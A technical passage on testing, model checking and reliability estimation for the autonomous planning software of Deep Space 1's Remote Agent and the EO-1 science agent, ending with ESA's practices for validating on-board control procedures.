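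One of the simpler constraints concerned the ion engine, whose schedule consisted of thrust segments and idle segments. There could be no gaps between them, so every idle segment had to begin exactly when a thrust segment ended and end exactly when another began. The translation program split this into two rules, one for each end of the idle segment, so that an error report would show which end was wrong. In first-order logic, which expresses statements about "every" and "some" object, the rule for the later end is

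∀x [ Idle(x) → ∃y ( Thrust(y) ∧ Meets(x, y) ) ].

In words, every idle segment x in the plan meets a thrust segment y, meaning that x ends at the instant y starts. Suppose a plan has the engine idle from 10:00 to 14:00 and starts the next thrust segment at 14:05. The query finds the idle segment but no thrust segment starting at 14:00, so the checker reports an anomaly and names the idle segment.

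Feather first translated a few constraints into queries by hand to see whether the idea would work. The full model had more than 200 constraints, counting each lowest-level clause separately, and the planning team kept changing them, so Feather wrote a program that could translate any constraint in the planner's language. When the constraints changed, the team regenerated all the queries, and this needed a correction by hand only once.

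### More than a pass or a fail

A plan with no idle segments satisfies the rule about idle segments, because nothing in it could break the rule. A thousand such plans would all pass without showing anything about how the planner handles idle segments. The checker therefore reported these trivial passes separately, so that the planning engineers could see which constraints a set of tests had actually exercised.

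Another kind of pass depended on the next plan. Each plan covered only a limited period, so it could end with an idle segment when the thrust segment that followed was in the next plan. The checker accepted such a plan up to its end and listed the condition that the next plan would have to meet, which a simple "pass" would not have shown.

The engineers wanted to know the reason for an ordinary pass. If a rule required every thrusting interval to be followed by an idle one, the checker listed each thrusting interval with the idle interval that satisfied the rule. An engineer could see from these pairs whether the checker had matched the wrong activities.

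The planner also recorded which constraints had led it to include each activity. The checker compared this record with the constraints that it had found relevant itself, and the two had to match exactly. This comparison helped Feather find false passes, which were the hardest errors to notice. Feather also put deliberate mistakes into real plans to see whether the checker would catch them.

False alarms were easier to spot. When the checker reported many anomalies, Feather usually assumed that the checker was wrong, then found and corrected the misunderstanding. This was sensible, since real errors in plans were rare and Feather took doubtful cases to the planning experts. But it meant that Feather learned the rules partly from the planner's output and, as at Sizewell B, risked introducing a mistake into the checker while correcting it.

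### Why the planner's own model was not enough

The automatically translated rules all came from the planner's model of the spacecraft, so they could reveal faults in the planner's search but not in the model itself. Suppose a camera needs 20 minutes to warm up and the model allows 10. The planner would schedule 10 minutes, the checker would look for 10 minutes, and the plan would pass. No number of extra test runs would expose this error, because the planner and the checker share it.

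Smith and colleagues saw little point in validating the model against itself, so the planning team wrote a small, separate set of requirements in first-order logic. Spacecraft engineers checked English versions of the requirements for accuracy and completeness. The oracle then tested plans against the logical versions.

This made the check more independent, but not fully. The engineers could approve only the requirements they were shown, and they read them in English rather than in the logic the oracle used. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the list might be incomplete or the translations wrong, and said methods for dealing with both problems were still needed.

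Smith found that the separate rules could also expose mistakes in the planner's own constraints. The planner's language allowed only certain forms of constraint, so the planner's developers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several smaller ones that were meant to add up to it. The database language was more flexible, and Smith could often write the original rule as a single query. If a plan satisfied all the smaller rules but broke the original one, the developers had split it wrongly.

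### Choosing a few hundred cases out of billions

With the oracles in place, the team had to decide which planning problems to test. Smith and colleagues described each problem by 20 parameters, including the start time, the direction the spacecraft pointed, the number of images to take and the time needed for a turn. Some parameters had infinitely many possible values, so the testers picked a few for each, usually values where they expected trouble or simply a high, a middle and a low one. That still left about 30 billion combinations before the testers ruled out the impossible ones.

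All-pairs selection reduces this number drastically by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. For three switches that can each be on or off, there are eight combinations, but four are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

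For any two switches, the table includes all four combinations of settings. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and Smith and colleagues note that a few hundred tests can cover a system with 80 or more parameters. However, the four tests in the table never turn on all three switches together, so they would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

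Failures in all-pairs tests are also hard to diagnose, because each test differs from the normal case in many ways. The testers added an "all-values" set, which started from a planning problem that was known to work and changed one parameter at a time until every chosen value had appeared at least once. If one of these tests failed, the changed value was probably the cause. The testers could then look for the same value in the failed all-pairs tests and provisionally attribute those failures to the same bug.

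Smith and colleagues give the total as 289 cases, but the sets they list add up to 267, with 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 for the planner's interfaces with other software. Bernard and colleagues report about 269 planner tests. The difference hardly affects the conclusions, but calculating a failure rate from "the number of passed runs" would require an exact count.

Such a calculation would be invalid here anyway, because the testers chose varied cases to find bugs instead of sampling them from the operational profile.

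### What the tests cost and what they found

A new version of the software arrived every six to eight weeks, and the testers ran the full set of cases on each one. Each cycle took 5.6 work-weeks. Running the cases and the oracles took only 0.1 of a week, or about half a day. Updating and debugging the tests and tools took 3 weeks, reviewing the oracles' output took 1.5, and filing bug reports and confirming repairs took half a week each.

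Automated tests took very little effort to run and judge, but people still had to work out why a test had failed. Fifty failures to produce a plan could have fifty causes or one, and a tester had to read through a record of the planner's search or compare it with that of a similar problem that had worked. Plans that broke a rule were easier to diagnose, because the oracle identified the activities involved. The software's interfaces also changed constantly. If a tester missed a change, a case could run with the wrong inputs, and it might then pass when the intended case would have failed.

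Smith and colleagues counted the bugs that each kind of test found:

| Type of bug | Found by all-values tests | Found by all-pairs tests only | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Tests that changed one value at a time found more than half of the known bugs. The all-pairs tests helped most in finding failures to produce a plan in time, which often came from several constraints interacting. Together the two sets found 88% of the known bugs that led to a missing or incorrect plan, but only about half of those in the interfaces and the planning engine. The remaining bugs were found through the interface tests or by chance during development. These percentages cover only known bugs, so they probably overstate the share of all bugs that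 the tests caught.

One bug that all-pairs testing missed depended on three quantities: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next session of asteroid photographs, and the time needed to turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid. The team found it by luck while integrating the software. An equation relating the three quantities would have shown which combinations were dangerous, but the testers had chosen their values without analysing the model this way. Testing every three-way combination of the chosen values might have caught the bug, but only if one of those combinations was dangerous.

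### A change of plan two months before flight

The testers had concentrated on variations of the two sets of goals they expected to use in flight, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. They thought this reasonable because the goals would be settled well in advance. In March 1999, however, the mission's managers decided to leave the camera on between uses because of concerns about temperature. They also limited the engine to about 12 hours of thrust. The team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one.

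The shorter schedule was harder to plan. In the six-day version, the planner could use the spare time between activities to avoid conflicts. Without it, the planner had to undo its choices and try again much more often, and it sometimes ran out of time. Smith and colleagues say in one place that the new goals exposed no new bugs and in another that the new goals caused new failures to produce a plan. They may not have counted a slow search as a bug, though it would still leave a spacecraft waiting for a plan.

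*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, explains that the testers had also assumed turns would take at most 20 minutes. Real turns could take more than an hour. Turn length was one of the 20 parameters, so the simulator could represent longer turns, but the testers never tried one. This omission undermines a bound on the failure rate as much as if the simulator could not model longer turns at all.

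The team had too little time to rebuild the whole test set around the new scenario, so it concentrated on whether the planner could produce a new plan whenever a failure led the executive to request one. A two-day scenario contains 172,800 seconds, each a possible starting time. The engineers studied the model and found 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change. They then tested 88 starting times at, near or between those moments, rather than a random sample.

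The 88 cases revealed two new bugs. The team also calculated from the results that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of all possible starting times, or roughly 14 minutes in the two days. They prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if this happened.

Unlike the earlier tests, the 88 cases led to an estimate of how often the planner would fail. This was possible because the engineers had reason to think that plans starting between two neighbouring boundaries would behave alike, so one case could represent thousands of starting times. The estimate depends on that reasoning, and the tests would miss any boundary the engineers had overlooked. It also covers only changes in the starting time.

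Smith and colleagues concluded that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability" of the planner as a whole. They thought the tests had probably left gaps, but they could not measure those either. They could report that the tests had given the flight managers enough confidence to approve the experiment, and that the planner then worked.

### Two tasks waiting for each other

The two-day scenario began on Monday, 17 May 1999, at 11:04 a.m. California time. The engineers soon noticed that the planner, while making its first plan, backtracked much more often than it had on the ground the day before, on what was supposed to be the same problem. They later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets, which was not the same on the spacecraft as on the test computer. The plan was correct, so the difference did no harm, but the final rehearsal had tested a slightly different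 problem from the one in flight.

At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, roughly 20 hours after the start, the engineers noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy and most of the software was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team collected what information it could, ended the run, and found the cause by late afternoon.

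The executive ran several tasks at once, with the computer switching between them. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how two of these tasks could block each other. Each depended on signals from the other. To avoid missing a signal, a task kept count of the signals it had already dealt with. If the count had not changed, the task stopped and waited for the next signal. The failure happened when events fell in this order:

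1. Task A checks the count, finds no new signal and is about to start waiting.
2. Before it does, the computer switches to task B, which sends a signal. The count goes up, but nothing is waiting yet, so the signal wakes nothing.
3. The computer switches back to task A, which has already made its check and now starts waiting for a signal that has been and gone.
4. Task B waits for the signal that task A would have sent next. Neither task can continue.

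This is a deadlock. The programmers could have prevented it by putting the check and the start of the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the computer may not switch to another task that could interfere. Task B's signal would then have come either before the check, so that task A noticed it, or after the wait began, so that it woke task A.

Testing missed the deadlock because the order of events that caused it had never come up on the ground. Havelund and colleagues report that it did not appear in more than 300 hours of testing on the flight system testbed at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built and ran the mission. According to Bernard and colleagues, the two tasks had gone through the same steps thousands of times on various ground computers without a deadlock. The plan checker could not have found the error, because the plan was correct. The executive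 did not need a better oracle either, since anyone running a test would probably have noticed that it had stopped.

### How much 300 clean hours can show

If deadlocks occur at random at a constant rate, 300 hours without one gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/300, or about 0.01 deadlocks per hour. For an experiment that would last two days, this is less reassuring than it sounds.

At that rate, the chance of at least one deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight is

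1 − e^(−0.01 × 20) ≈ 18%.

The clean record was therefore compatible with a nearly one-in-five chance of a failure in those 20 hours. This is an upper limit, and the true chance may have been much lower. An observer who starts with no preference among the possible failure rates, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, would put the chance at 20/320, or about 6%. On either figure, the failure was unlikely but not very surprising.

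To bring the upper limit on the chance of deadlock in a 20-hour flight down to 1%, the team would have needed about 6,000 hours without a deadlock, or eight months of continuous running. The most realistic test computers could not run faster than real time, and the Deep Space 1 project had few of them. The Remote Agent team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of these machines. Nayak and colleagues describe how the team therefore ran many variations on cheap, simple simulators, tested the most likely faults on a better one, and ran little more than the expected scenario on the most realistic machines.

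The simple simulators could run up to 35 times faster than real time, fast enough to simulate 6,000 hours in about a week. But they did this partly by skipping idle periods, and they often ran on a different processor from the one in the spacecraft. These differences matter little when checking whether a plan is correct, but a great deal when looking for an error that depends on which of two tasks runs first.

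These calculations also assume that timing on the testbed matched timing in flight. Havelund and colleagues warn that the order in which tasks run is very sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else the computer is doing. If conditions in flight made the fatal order five times as common as on the testbed, the highest rate compatible with the test results would be 0.05 per hour, and the upper limit on the chance of a deadlock in 20 hours would rise from 18% to 63%. We cannot tell from one deadlock whether the flight was unlucky or its timing was different.

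### Checking every order of events

A test checks only the order in which the computer happens to run the tasks. A model checker examines every possible order in a simplified model of the program, including unlikely ones.

The checker can cover every possible ordering of steps without running each one separately. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but at any moment each task is in one of 11 positions, from not started to finished, which makes only 121 combinations. The checker considers each combination once for every set of values that the program's variables can have there, however many orderings lead to it. If it finds a forbidden state, it prints the sequence of steps that led there so programmers can follow it.

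A group at NASA's Ames Research Center had applied the model checker SPIN to part of the executive in April and May 1997, two years before the flight. They rewrote about 3,000 lines of code as a 500-line model, then checked whether a task always gives up its claims on the spacecraft's equipment before it ends, and whether it is always stopped if a condition it depends on becomes false.

SPIN found five errors, four of which arose when tasks interleaved in unexpected ways. One was in a monitoring task that slept until something changed on the spacecraft. The task checked for changes and went to sleep if it found none, so it missed any change that came between the check and the sleep. Havelund and colleagues describe this error as identical in form to the one that later stopped the Remote Agent in flight. They had already proposed the right remedy, a critical section around the check and the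 sleep.

Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more. Together they took a little over twice the labour of one cycle of planner tests. SPIN took at most 20 seconds to check each model. The Remote Agent's programmers said testing would probably not have found these errors.

The group did not check the code that failed in flight. It was trying out the method in 1997 and had neither the assignment nor the staff to verify the whole executive. The faulty code was also written after that study ended, so the programmers had already heard about this type of mistake when someone made it again in another part of the software. Searching all new code for the same pattern might have caught it.

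After the deadlock, the Ames group wanted to know whether its tools could have found the error. The Remote Agent team gave it the source code on the Friday of that week without saying where the fault was. Some members of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, helped by the resemblance to the 1997 error. Others, who were not told what the suspected error was, turned those lines into a small Java model. By Sunday, Java PathFinder, a tool that translated the model for SPIN, had found the deadlock that had occurred in flight. The group already knew that an error existed and roughly what sort it was, whereas engineers checking a whole program before launch would have known neither.

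Like a proof, model checking covers only what is in the model. In 1997 the group left out most of the code's details and limited the number of tasks. They hadn't proved that these simplifications would preserve every error, and they acknowledged that some might have been lost. All five errors they found were real, which suggests that the method raises few false alarms but doesn't show how many errors it missed.

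Tests of the complete software can find faults that a 500-line model of how tasks share equipment leaves out. Nayak and colleagues recall that new problems appeared as the Remote Agent moved to test computers that were increasingly similar to the real spacecraft. Functions that the software relied on were missing or behaved differently from what the programmers expected. Simulation is therefore still needed to check how the software works with its surroundings, while model checking is much better suited to finding faults that depend on rare timings within the software.

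Bernard and colleagues came to a similar view after the flight. Their tests had concentrated on the model of the spacecraft and had covered the underlying programs only as a side effect. They recommended formal methods for those programs, especially where many tasks run at once. Formal methods are expensive, but many missions could use the same programs and share the cost.

### Why the patch stayed on the ground

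The team wrote a patch for the deadlock and designed a six-hour scenario to cover what the first run had not reached. They prepared and tested both overnight, in about ten hours. The mission's managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch because they judged that it had not been tested enough and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours.

The decision to fly software with a known fault when a repair was available can be defended. One deadlock in roughly 320 hours on the ground and in flight suggests about a 2% chance of another in the next six hours, though a rate based on a single failure is very uncertain. The patched software had been tested far less. Even if all ten hours had gone into testing it and it had never failed, that would have ruled out only rates above about 0.3 failures an hour. An argument that the patch affected nothing else could have justified more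 confidence, but the managers would have had to accept it within a day or two. The Ames group finished its analysis two days after the second run, too late to help.

The managers were also following a policy that the team had adopted months earlier. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had voted on every proposed change to the Remote Agent, because the software had already been through several rounds of tests. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. It often preferred to keep a known bug and adjust the scenario so that the bug would not matter. For the second run, the team similarly prepared a procedure that would let it meet most of its remaining goals even if the deadlock came back.

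The deadlock did not come back that Friday, but another problem appeared. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, leaving the software with wrong information about the engine. The engineers had known that the software could not handle lost messages, but had decided that fixing this was beyond the scope of the experiment. This time the error was harmless, and the run continued to the end. The team reported that it had met all of its objectives for the flight. The objectives were to demonstrate abilities, such as making a new plan after a failure, so the software could meet them all even if it had faults.

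## The EO-1 science agent and its years of simulated operation

The Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for parts of a single week, but a later agent, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, stayed in use for more than a decade. A team led by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote it for Earth Observing One (EO-1), a NASA satellite that had been photographing the Earth since late 2000. The agent searched new images for eruptions, floods, ice and cloud, and changed the satellite's schedule in response. If it detected fresh lava on Mount Etna, for example, it could arrange another photograph on a later pass. It made its first autonomous observation in January 2004.

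EO-1 was in contact with the ground for only about eight ten-minute periods a day, so the agent did most of its work unmonitored. The mission had cost more than $100 million, but the agent was a demonstration with little time or money for testing. Cichy, Chien and colleagues explain in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* that the team therefore concentrated on preventing threats to the satellite and could tolerate a missed photograph.

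### Three layers of software

A planner called CASPER scheduled activities, such as taking a photograph or sending data to the ground, and needed tens of minutes to change its plan. An executive called SCL expanded each activity into detailed commands and could react within seconds. The satellite's original flight software then carried out these commands just as it did those from the ground.

Each layer checked the one above. Before sending a command, the executive checked that the satellite was in the right state for it. The flight software rejected dangerous commands from any source and could put the satellite into a safe mode. For example, the Hyperion camera could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. Whenever the planner scheduled the camera to switch on, it also scheduled it to switch off within that limit. If the camera still stayed on too long, the executive would switch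 it off, and if the executive failed to, the flight software would.

*Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reports that reviewers studied more than 80 ways in which incorrect operation could harm the satellite. The team then put safeguards against these hazards into as many layers as it reasonably could. This protects well against a mistake in one layer, but less well against a mistake that several layers share. The team took many of the limits for both the planner and the executive from the same EO-1 operations documents, so an error in those documents could have got past both.

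### Choosing from 68 billion combinations

Each test case covered seven simulated days, with several opportunities to take and analyse images. Cichy and colleagues described a case with 36 parameters, 22 for the satellite's state (such as whether a camera cover was open) and 14 for the mission (such as when a ground station came into view). Even if each parameter had only two values, one normal and one faulty, there would be 2^36 combinations, or more than 68 billion. A run took a few hours, and at two hours each, one computer would need about 16 million years to run them all.

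*Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, described an earlier plan with two more parameters. They intended to try five values of each parameter, varying the parameters first one at a time and then in pairs. The pairs alone came to 17,575 combinations of values, which they hoped to cover in fewer than 100 tests with the all-pairs method used for the Remote Agent. Cichy and colleagues later described three sets of cases, all starting from a typical week's work.

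In the baseline set of tests, the satellite followed its expected routine. It turned towards a target, took a photograph and turned back. It usually did this five times before sending the data to the ground and clearing its recorder. The team knew this routine well, so they could easily trace the cause of a failure.

The testers sorted the values of each parameter into nominal, off-nominal (unusual but acceptable) and extreme (failure conditions). For the stochastic set, they then drew values at random from a normal distribution centred on the nominal value. The standard deviation was half the width of the off-nominal range, so about 95% of draws were nominal or off-nominal. For example, the satellite normally entered the Earth's shadow 60 minutes after the start of an orbit, and a difference of up to 5 minutes counted as off-nominal, so the standard deviation was 2.5 minutes. About 1 draw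 in 20 fell outside 55 to 65 minutes, and only about 1 in 16,000 was more than 10 minutes early or late.

Such a distribution rarely produces several extreme values at once. If the parameters vary independently, two given parameters are both extreme in about 1 case in 400, and three in about 1 in 8,000. The testers also made sets that favoured off-nominal and extreme values, but the results from these sets would have to be reweighted to estimate a failure rate. Even the nominal set followed the operational profile only roughly, because the testers based its spread on their own categories rather than on a count of how often each value occurred in orbit.

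The environmental set introduced unexpected events during a run. The simulator varied the effects of the agent's commands, and it could also change any parameter at a set time, or at a set interval after some activity, even if the agent had done nothing to cause the change. This let the testers create events that were missing from the planner's model. But they could only change parameters that the simulator had, so they could not test the agent against a device or an effect that nobody had simulated.

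### What the release gates could show

The automated tests covered more than six years of simulated operation in the first six months, or about 313 seven-day cases. The team was changing the software during those months, so these cases can't be combined to bound the failure rate of any one version. If they had all tested the same version and none had failed, the zero-failure bound on the chance of failure in a week would be about 1%.

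The rule for clearing a new version, or build, for flight gives a better starting point. Each build had to complete a minimum period of simulated operation without an identified failure, and the period depended on the type of computer. Treating each week as one test case gives these bounds at 95% confidence:

| Test computers | Period required | Seven-day cases | Upper bound on failures per case |
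|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris workstations | 1 year | 52 | about 6% |
| Single-board computers running the flight operating system | 1 month | about 4 | about 53% |
| Flight testbeds | 1 week | 1 | 95% |

Software with a failure rate at the workstation bound would fail about three times a year. The single week on a flight testbed provides almost no statistical evidence of reliability, since software that failed in 19 weeks out of 20 would still have a 5% chance of passing.

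The bound was therefore tightest on the workstations, which least resembled the satellite. Cichy and colleagues regarded them as useful mainly for testing the assumptions in the planner's and executive's models. The workstations could not reproduce the flight computer's timing, and a timing error had stopped the Remote Agent. But they could run faster than real time, unlike the single-board computers and flight testbeds. The team would have needed about four months per build to reach the 6% bound on the three testbeds that ran EO-1's flight software.

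Even the 6% bound holds only if the cases are independent and drawn from the operational profile, the simulator is faithful, and the oracle misses no failures. The campaign did not fully meet these standard conditions. As in the reactor test, any failure before a repair would also count against the repaired build. Seven-day cases could not reveal a fault that took a month to build up.

### Three oracles and a shared error

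On the workstations and single-board computers, a software simulator checked the timing, state and resource use of each activity against the planner's own model. These checks could show if the planner broke the model's rules or the executive carried out a plan incorrectly, but they could not show if a rule in the model was wrong. The Remote Agent's automatically translated plan checks had the same limitation.

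The second oracle, called a safety monitor, was more independent. Its developers wrote it without knowledge of the planner's or executive's models. It read only the commands that the agent issued, to track whether the satellite was breaking a safety or operating rule. It could therefore catch a dangerous command caused by an error in the planner's model, even if the command was correct according to both the planner's and executive's models. However, the rules came from the same reviews that the team had used to build the models, so the monitor would probably have missed any hazard that the reviewers missed.

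The monitor also could not detect whether the agent was doing anything useful, because a satellite that never took a photograph could satisfy every safety rule. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes separate software that checked whether the planner had achieved a test's goals.

The third oracle was VSat, a satellite simulator that ran on the flight testbeds. Its developers worked independently of the agent's team, and the simulator included parts of the satellite that neither the planner nor the executive modelled. VSat had the best chance of exposing a wrong assumption about the satellite, but a build needed only one clean week on a flight testbed.

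The agent's safety checks were less independent than its three layers suggest, because the team used a program to translate some of the planner's rules into checks for the executive. This kept the layers consistent. The executive ran these checks just before sending commands, which helped when the satellite's real state differed from the one the planner had predicted. For example, if a plan needed the data recorder to be in recording mode and it was not, the executive could hold back the next command.

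Cichy and colleagues print an example for calibrating the Hyperion camera. A comment in the planner's model says the camera cover must be open, but the code below it requires the cover to be closed. The check translated from the model repeats both the comment and the contradictory requirement. The mistake may be only in the comment or the printed example, and it is not evidence of an error in the software that flew.

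It does show how a translated check copies an error. If the cover really had to be open and the code wrongly required it to be closed, the planner would schedule the calibration with the cover closed, the executive would confirm that it was closed, and the first oracle would find that the activity matched the planner's model. None of the three would catch the error, because their rule came from the same source. The safety monitor would flag the calibration only if one of its own rules forbade calibrating with the cover closed.

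The team had a better way to find such mistakes, because EO-1 had already been flying for about three years. They gave the planner old requests for photographs and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the planner's model might lack a rule. They also compared the agent's predictions with the satellite's recorded responses. These comparisons used evidence from outside the models, although they covered only activities the satellite had already performed.

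### Anomalies in flight

The team gave the agent control in stages. Chien and colleagues had planned to start with the executive alone, then send up plans made on the ground, then run the whole agent on the satellite with its commands blocked, and only then let it take control. The agent also ran on the data recorder's processor rather than the satellite's main computer, which limited the damage it could do by crashing.

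By July 2005, JPL had counted about 25 anomalies over 22 months, four of which had caused the mission to lose photographs. The most common cause was an error in the agent's models of the satellite. Tests had missed many of these errors because the simulators were also based on wrong assumptions about the satellite. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes one such case from July 2004, when the agent failed to start sending images to the ground.

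The executive's model required the satellite's transceiver to show the right voltage and current before it could be switched on, but the readings became valid only after it was on. The ground testbed had no transceiver, so the simulator supplied fixed readings, which happened to match those of a transceiver that was already on. The faulty rule therefore passed every time. More runs would not have exposed it, because the simulator could not produce the readings of a transceiver that was off.

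The fault did little harm because the executive also had a rule against clearing the recorder until the images had reached the ground. The images stayed on the recorder, and operators manually commanded the spacecraft to send them down. The team then removed the faulty rule from the model.

JPL's account of the other anomalies, together with *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues), shows how five more got past the ground tests:

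| Date | What happened in flight | What the ground tests lacked |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A camera rejected a command because parts of it were wrong | The simulated camera did not check one of the fields that the real one needed |
| November 2003 | The recorder's processor restarted while the agent was taking an image | The processor was 80% busy on the testbed but 100% busy in flight |
| April 2004 | A routine command from the ground made the processor restart | Testers had not sent the mix of commands that operators normally send |
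| Early 2005 | An image-analysis program overwrote part of the planner's memory | The testbed had no data recorder, so it had no valid image data |
| May 2005 | Ground software deleted a file while the planner was reading it, and the planner stopped | Nobody had tested this situation |

The simulation lacked the camera check and the recorder, just as it lacked the transceiver. The failures of April 2004 and May 2005 were different, because testers could probably have created both situations on the ground if they had thought of them. JPL learned from the April failure to operate the testbed as much like the real satellite as possible.

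The November failure also depended on an undocumented rule in the flight software. A low-priority task checked the computer's memory for errors. If other work kept it waiting for more than eight seconds, the satellite treated the delay as a fault. The team could not reproduce the failure on the testbed and found the rule only by reading the code, two and a half weeks later. They had already agreed to resume flight tests after three weeks even without an explanation.

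Some differences between the testbed and the satellite appeared only when the team compared timings. In flight, the cameras received their commands several seconds later than on the ground, which matters when a photograph takes eight seconds. The testbeds had no real cameras, so VSat had simulated their responses. One type of contact with the ground also made the testbed's main computer restart. Engineers eventually produced the same restart without the agent, concluded that the testbed was at fault, and went ahead with the flight test, which succeeded.

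Two planning failures are harder to classify. In February 2005 the planner tried to resolve a conflict between two overlapping photographs and left its schedule in an abnormal state. It then kept deleting every later photograph, and the mission lost 11. In June another overlap left the camera covers open, but the executive detected this and closed them before turning the satellite. The simulator could vary the number and timing of photographs, so it could probably have produced an overlap. JPL does not explain why testing missed the problem. The safety monitor could easily have let the February failure pass, since deleting photographs poses no danger.

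How the flight record compares with the release gate depends on what counts as a failure. Twenty-five anomalies in 22 months is about one every four weeks, whereas the workstation bound allows about one every 18 weeks. But the 25 include minor problems and operators' mistakes that the test oracles were not meant to catch. The four that resulted in lost photographs come to one every 24 weeks. The agent also ran only occasionally at first, so both rates were higher per week of actual use.

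Anomalies were generally more frequent after a new release. According to Chien and colleagues, the full simulation campaign had been invaluable for early versions, but the team did not repeat it for later ones because it had found that this took months "for little payoff". Later tests concentrated on what had changed. This was a sensible use of limited staff, but it left the later versions without a bound of their own.

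The agent became EO-1's main operating system in November 2004, and JPL credited it with saving about $1 million a year. NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* lists a total of more than 67,000 images and about 3 million commands for the agent by 2017. NASA (2017) announced that it would switch off the satellite on 30 March that year. Chien later judged that most of the anomalies came from interactions between parts of the system, not from basic programming errors.

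In about 690 weeks, the agent never caused the loss of the satellite. If the software and its use had stayed the same throughout, that record would put the chance of such a loss below about 0.4% a week at 95% confidence. That limit is far tighter than the 6% from the workstation gate, but it covers only the worst kind of failure and would still allow about a 20% chance of loss each year.

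## Procedures uploaded in flight and the 1998 loss of contact with SOHO

A full simulation campaign for a new release of EO-1's agent took months. Operators can also change what a spacecraft does by sending it a much smaller program written for one task. Such a program takes less time to test, but it may run only once, so engineers have no past runs from which to estimate how often it fails.

### Programs that operators can replace in flight

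An on-board control procedure is a small program that operators can load onto a flying spacecraft, run and replace without changing the rest of its software. The procedure engine, which is part of the flight software, runs it. ECSS's *Spacecraft on-board control procedures* (ECSS-E-ST-70-01C, 2010) is the European standard for these programs. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry. Several European missions had already used such procedures over the previous 25 years without a common standard.

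Suppose operators need to thaw a frozen valve while the spacecraft is out of contact. Their procedure might check that the battery is at least 60% full, switch on a heater, wait until the valve reaches 5°C or 30 minutes have passed, and switch the heater off. It might then check the temperature again. In the standard's terms, the battery check is a precondition and the last temperature check is a confirmation. Both are optional. Without a confirmation, the engine can report success because every command ran without an error, even if the valve is still frozen.

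Some procedures are part of the spacecraft's design, and engineers test them with it before launch. Others, such as the valve procedure, only operate the spacecraft, and operators can write them after launch without requalifying the whole spacecraft.

### Checks before the upload

The standard requires several kinds of check, each of which could catch a different mistake in the valve procedure:

| Check | What engineers look for | Example of a mistake |
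|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The text follows the grammar of the procedure language | A loop has no end |
| Consistency | Every name matches the spacecraft's database | The heater command has an old name |
| Dependencies | Any other procedures it calls will be available | It calls a procedure that is not on board |
| Constraints | It stays within limits on size, memory, processor use and how often it reads sensors | It reads the temperature too often |
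| Validation | It works in a test environment that represents the flight | It leaves the heater on after 30 minutes |
| Characterisation | Engineers can predict its memory use and longest running time | It could wait forever for the valve to warm up |

A program can make the first four checks without running the procedure. For validation, engineers also need tools that show which branches of the procedure their tests cover. Before the upload, they compute a checksum, a number derived from the code, and the engine does not load the procedure if the number no longer matches.

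Each group that writes procedures, such as the operations engineers or the software engineers, is responsible for validating its own. A single authority must approve running any operational procedure, partly to prevent two procedures from using the same device at once. But if a group misunderstands the spacecraft when it writes a procedure, it can easily repeat the mistake in the test.

The engine must also keep the rest of the flight software working when a procedure fails, for example by dividing by zero or running out of memory. ECSS explicitly excludes wrong values written to spacecraft settings from this protection, so the engine can't be expected to stop a valid command that is wrong for the spacecraft's current state.

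### Running the flight software on the ground

Pantoquilho's *Testing and Validating Operational Spacecraft Simulators* describes the simulators on which ESA's flight controllers test procedures. An emulator, a program that imitates the spacecraft's processor, runs the same binary file of flight software as the spacecraft. The simulator models everything else, including the spacecraft's equipment, its motion and the ground stations. Controllers send it commands through their normal control system, and its telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground, should be as realistic as possible.

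This removes one source of mismatch, because nobody has to write an imitation of the flight software. The equipment models are less certain. Developers start work about three years before launch, when the spacecraft's design is still changing, and rely on its documents. A mistake in a document can then get into both the procedure and the simulator, a shared error like the fixed transceiver readings that hid a fault from EO-1's testers. Users can make simulated equipment fail, but only in ways the developers have provided for.

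Controllers did most of their tests by hand. Pantoquilho explains that long series of commands are hard to automate because the right command depends on the spacecraft's state. Finished procedures and databases also arrived late, so some of the most serious problems were found only during the training that begins about six months before launch.

### Comparing each command with its telemetry

Monari, in *VIPER*, a 2024 thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, describes a tool that automates such tests for the Italian satellite maker Argotec. Its procedures run on the ground and send the satellite one command at a time, but testers could judge an uploaded procedure by its effects in the same way. Argotec wanted automation because manual tests are slow and often have low priority, so teams don't always test every procedure in full. The tool works through a procedure as follows:

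1. It checks the grammar and looks up every command and measurement in the mission's database.
2. It sends a command through the control software to a replica of the satellite on the ground.
3. It waits for reports that the satellite has accepted and completed the command.
4. It reads the relevant telemetry and compares it with the value that the procedure's author expected.
5. If the values match, it goes on to the next step.

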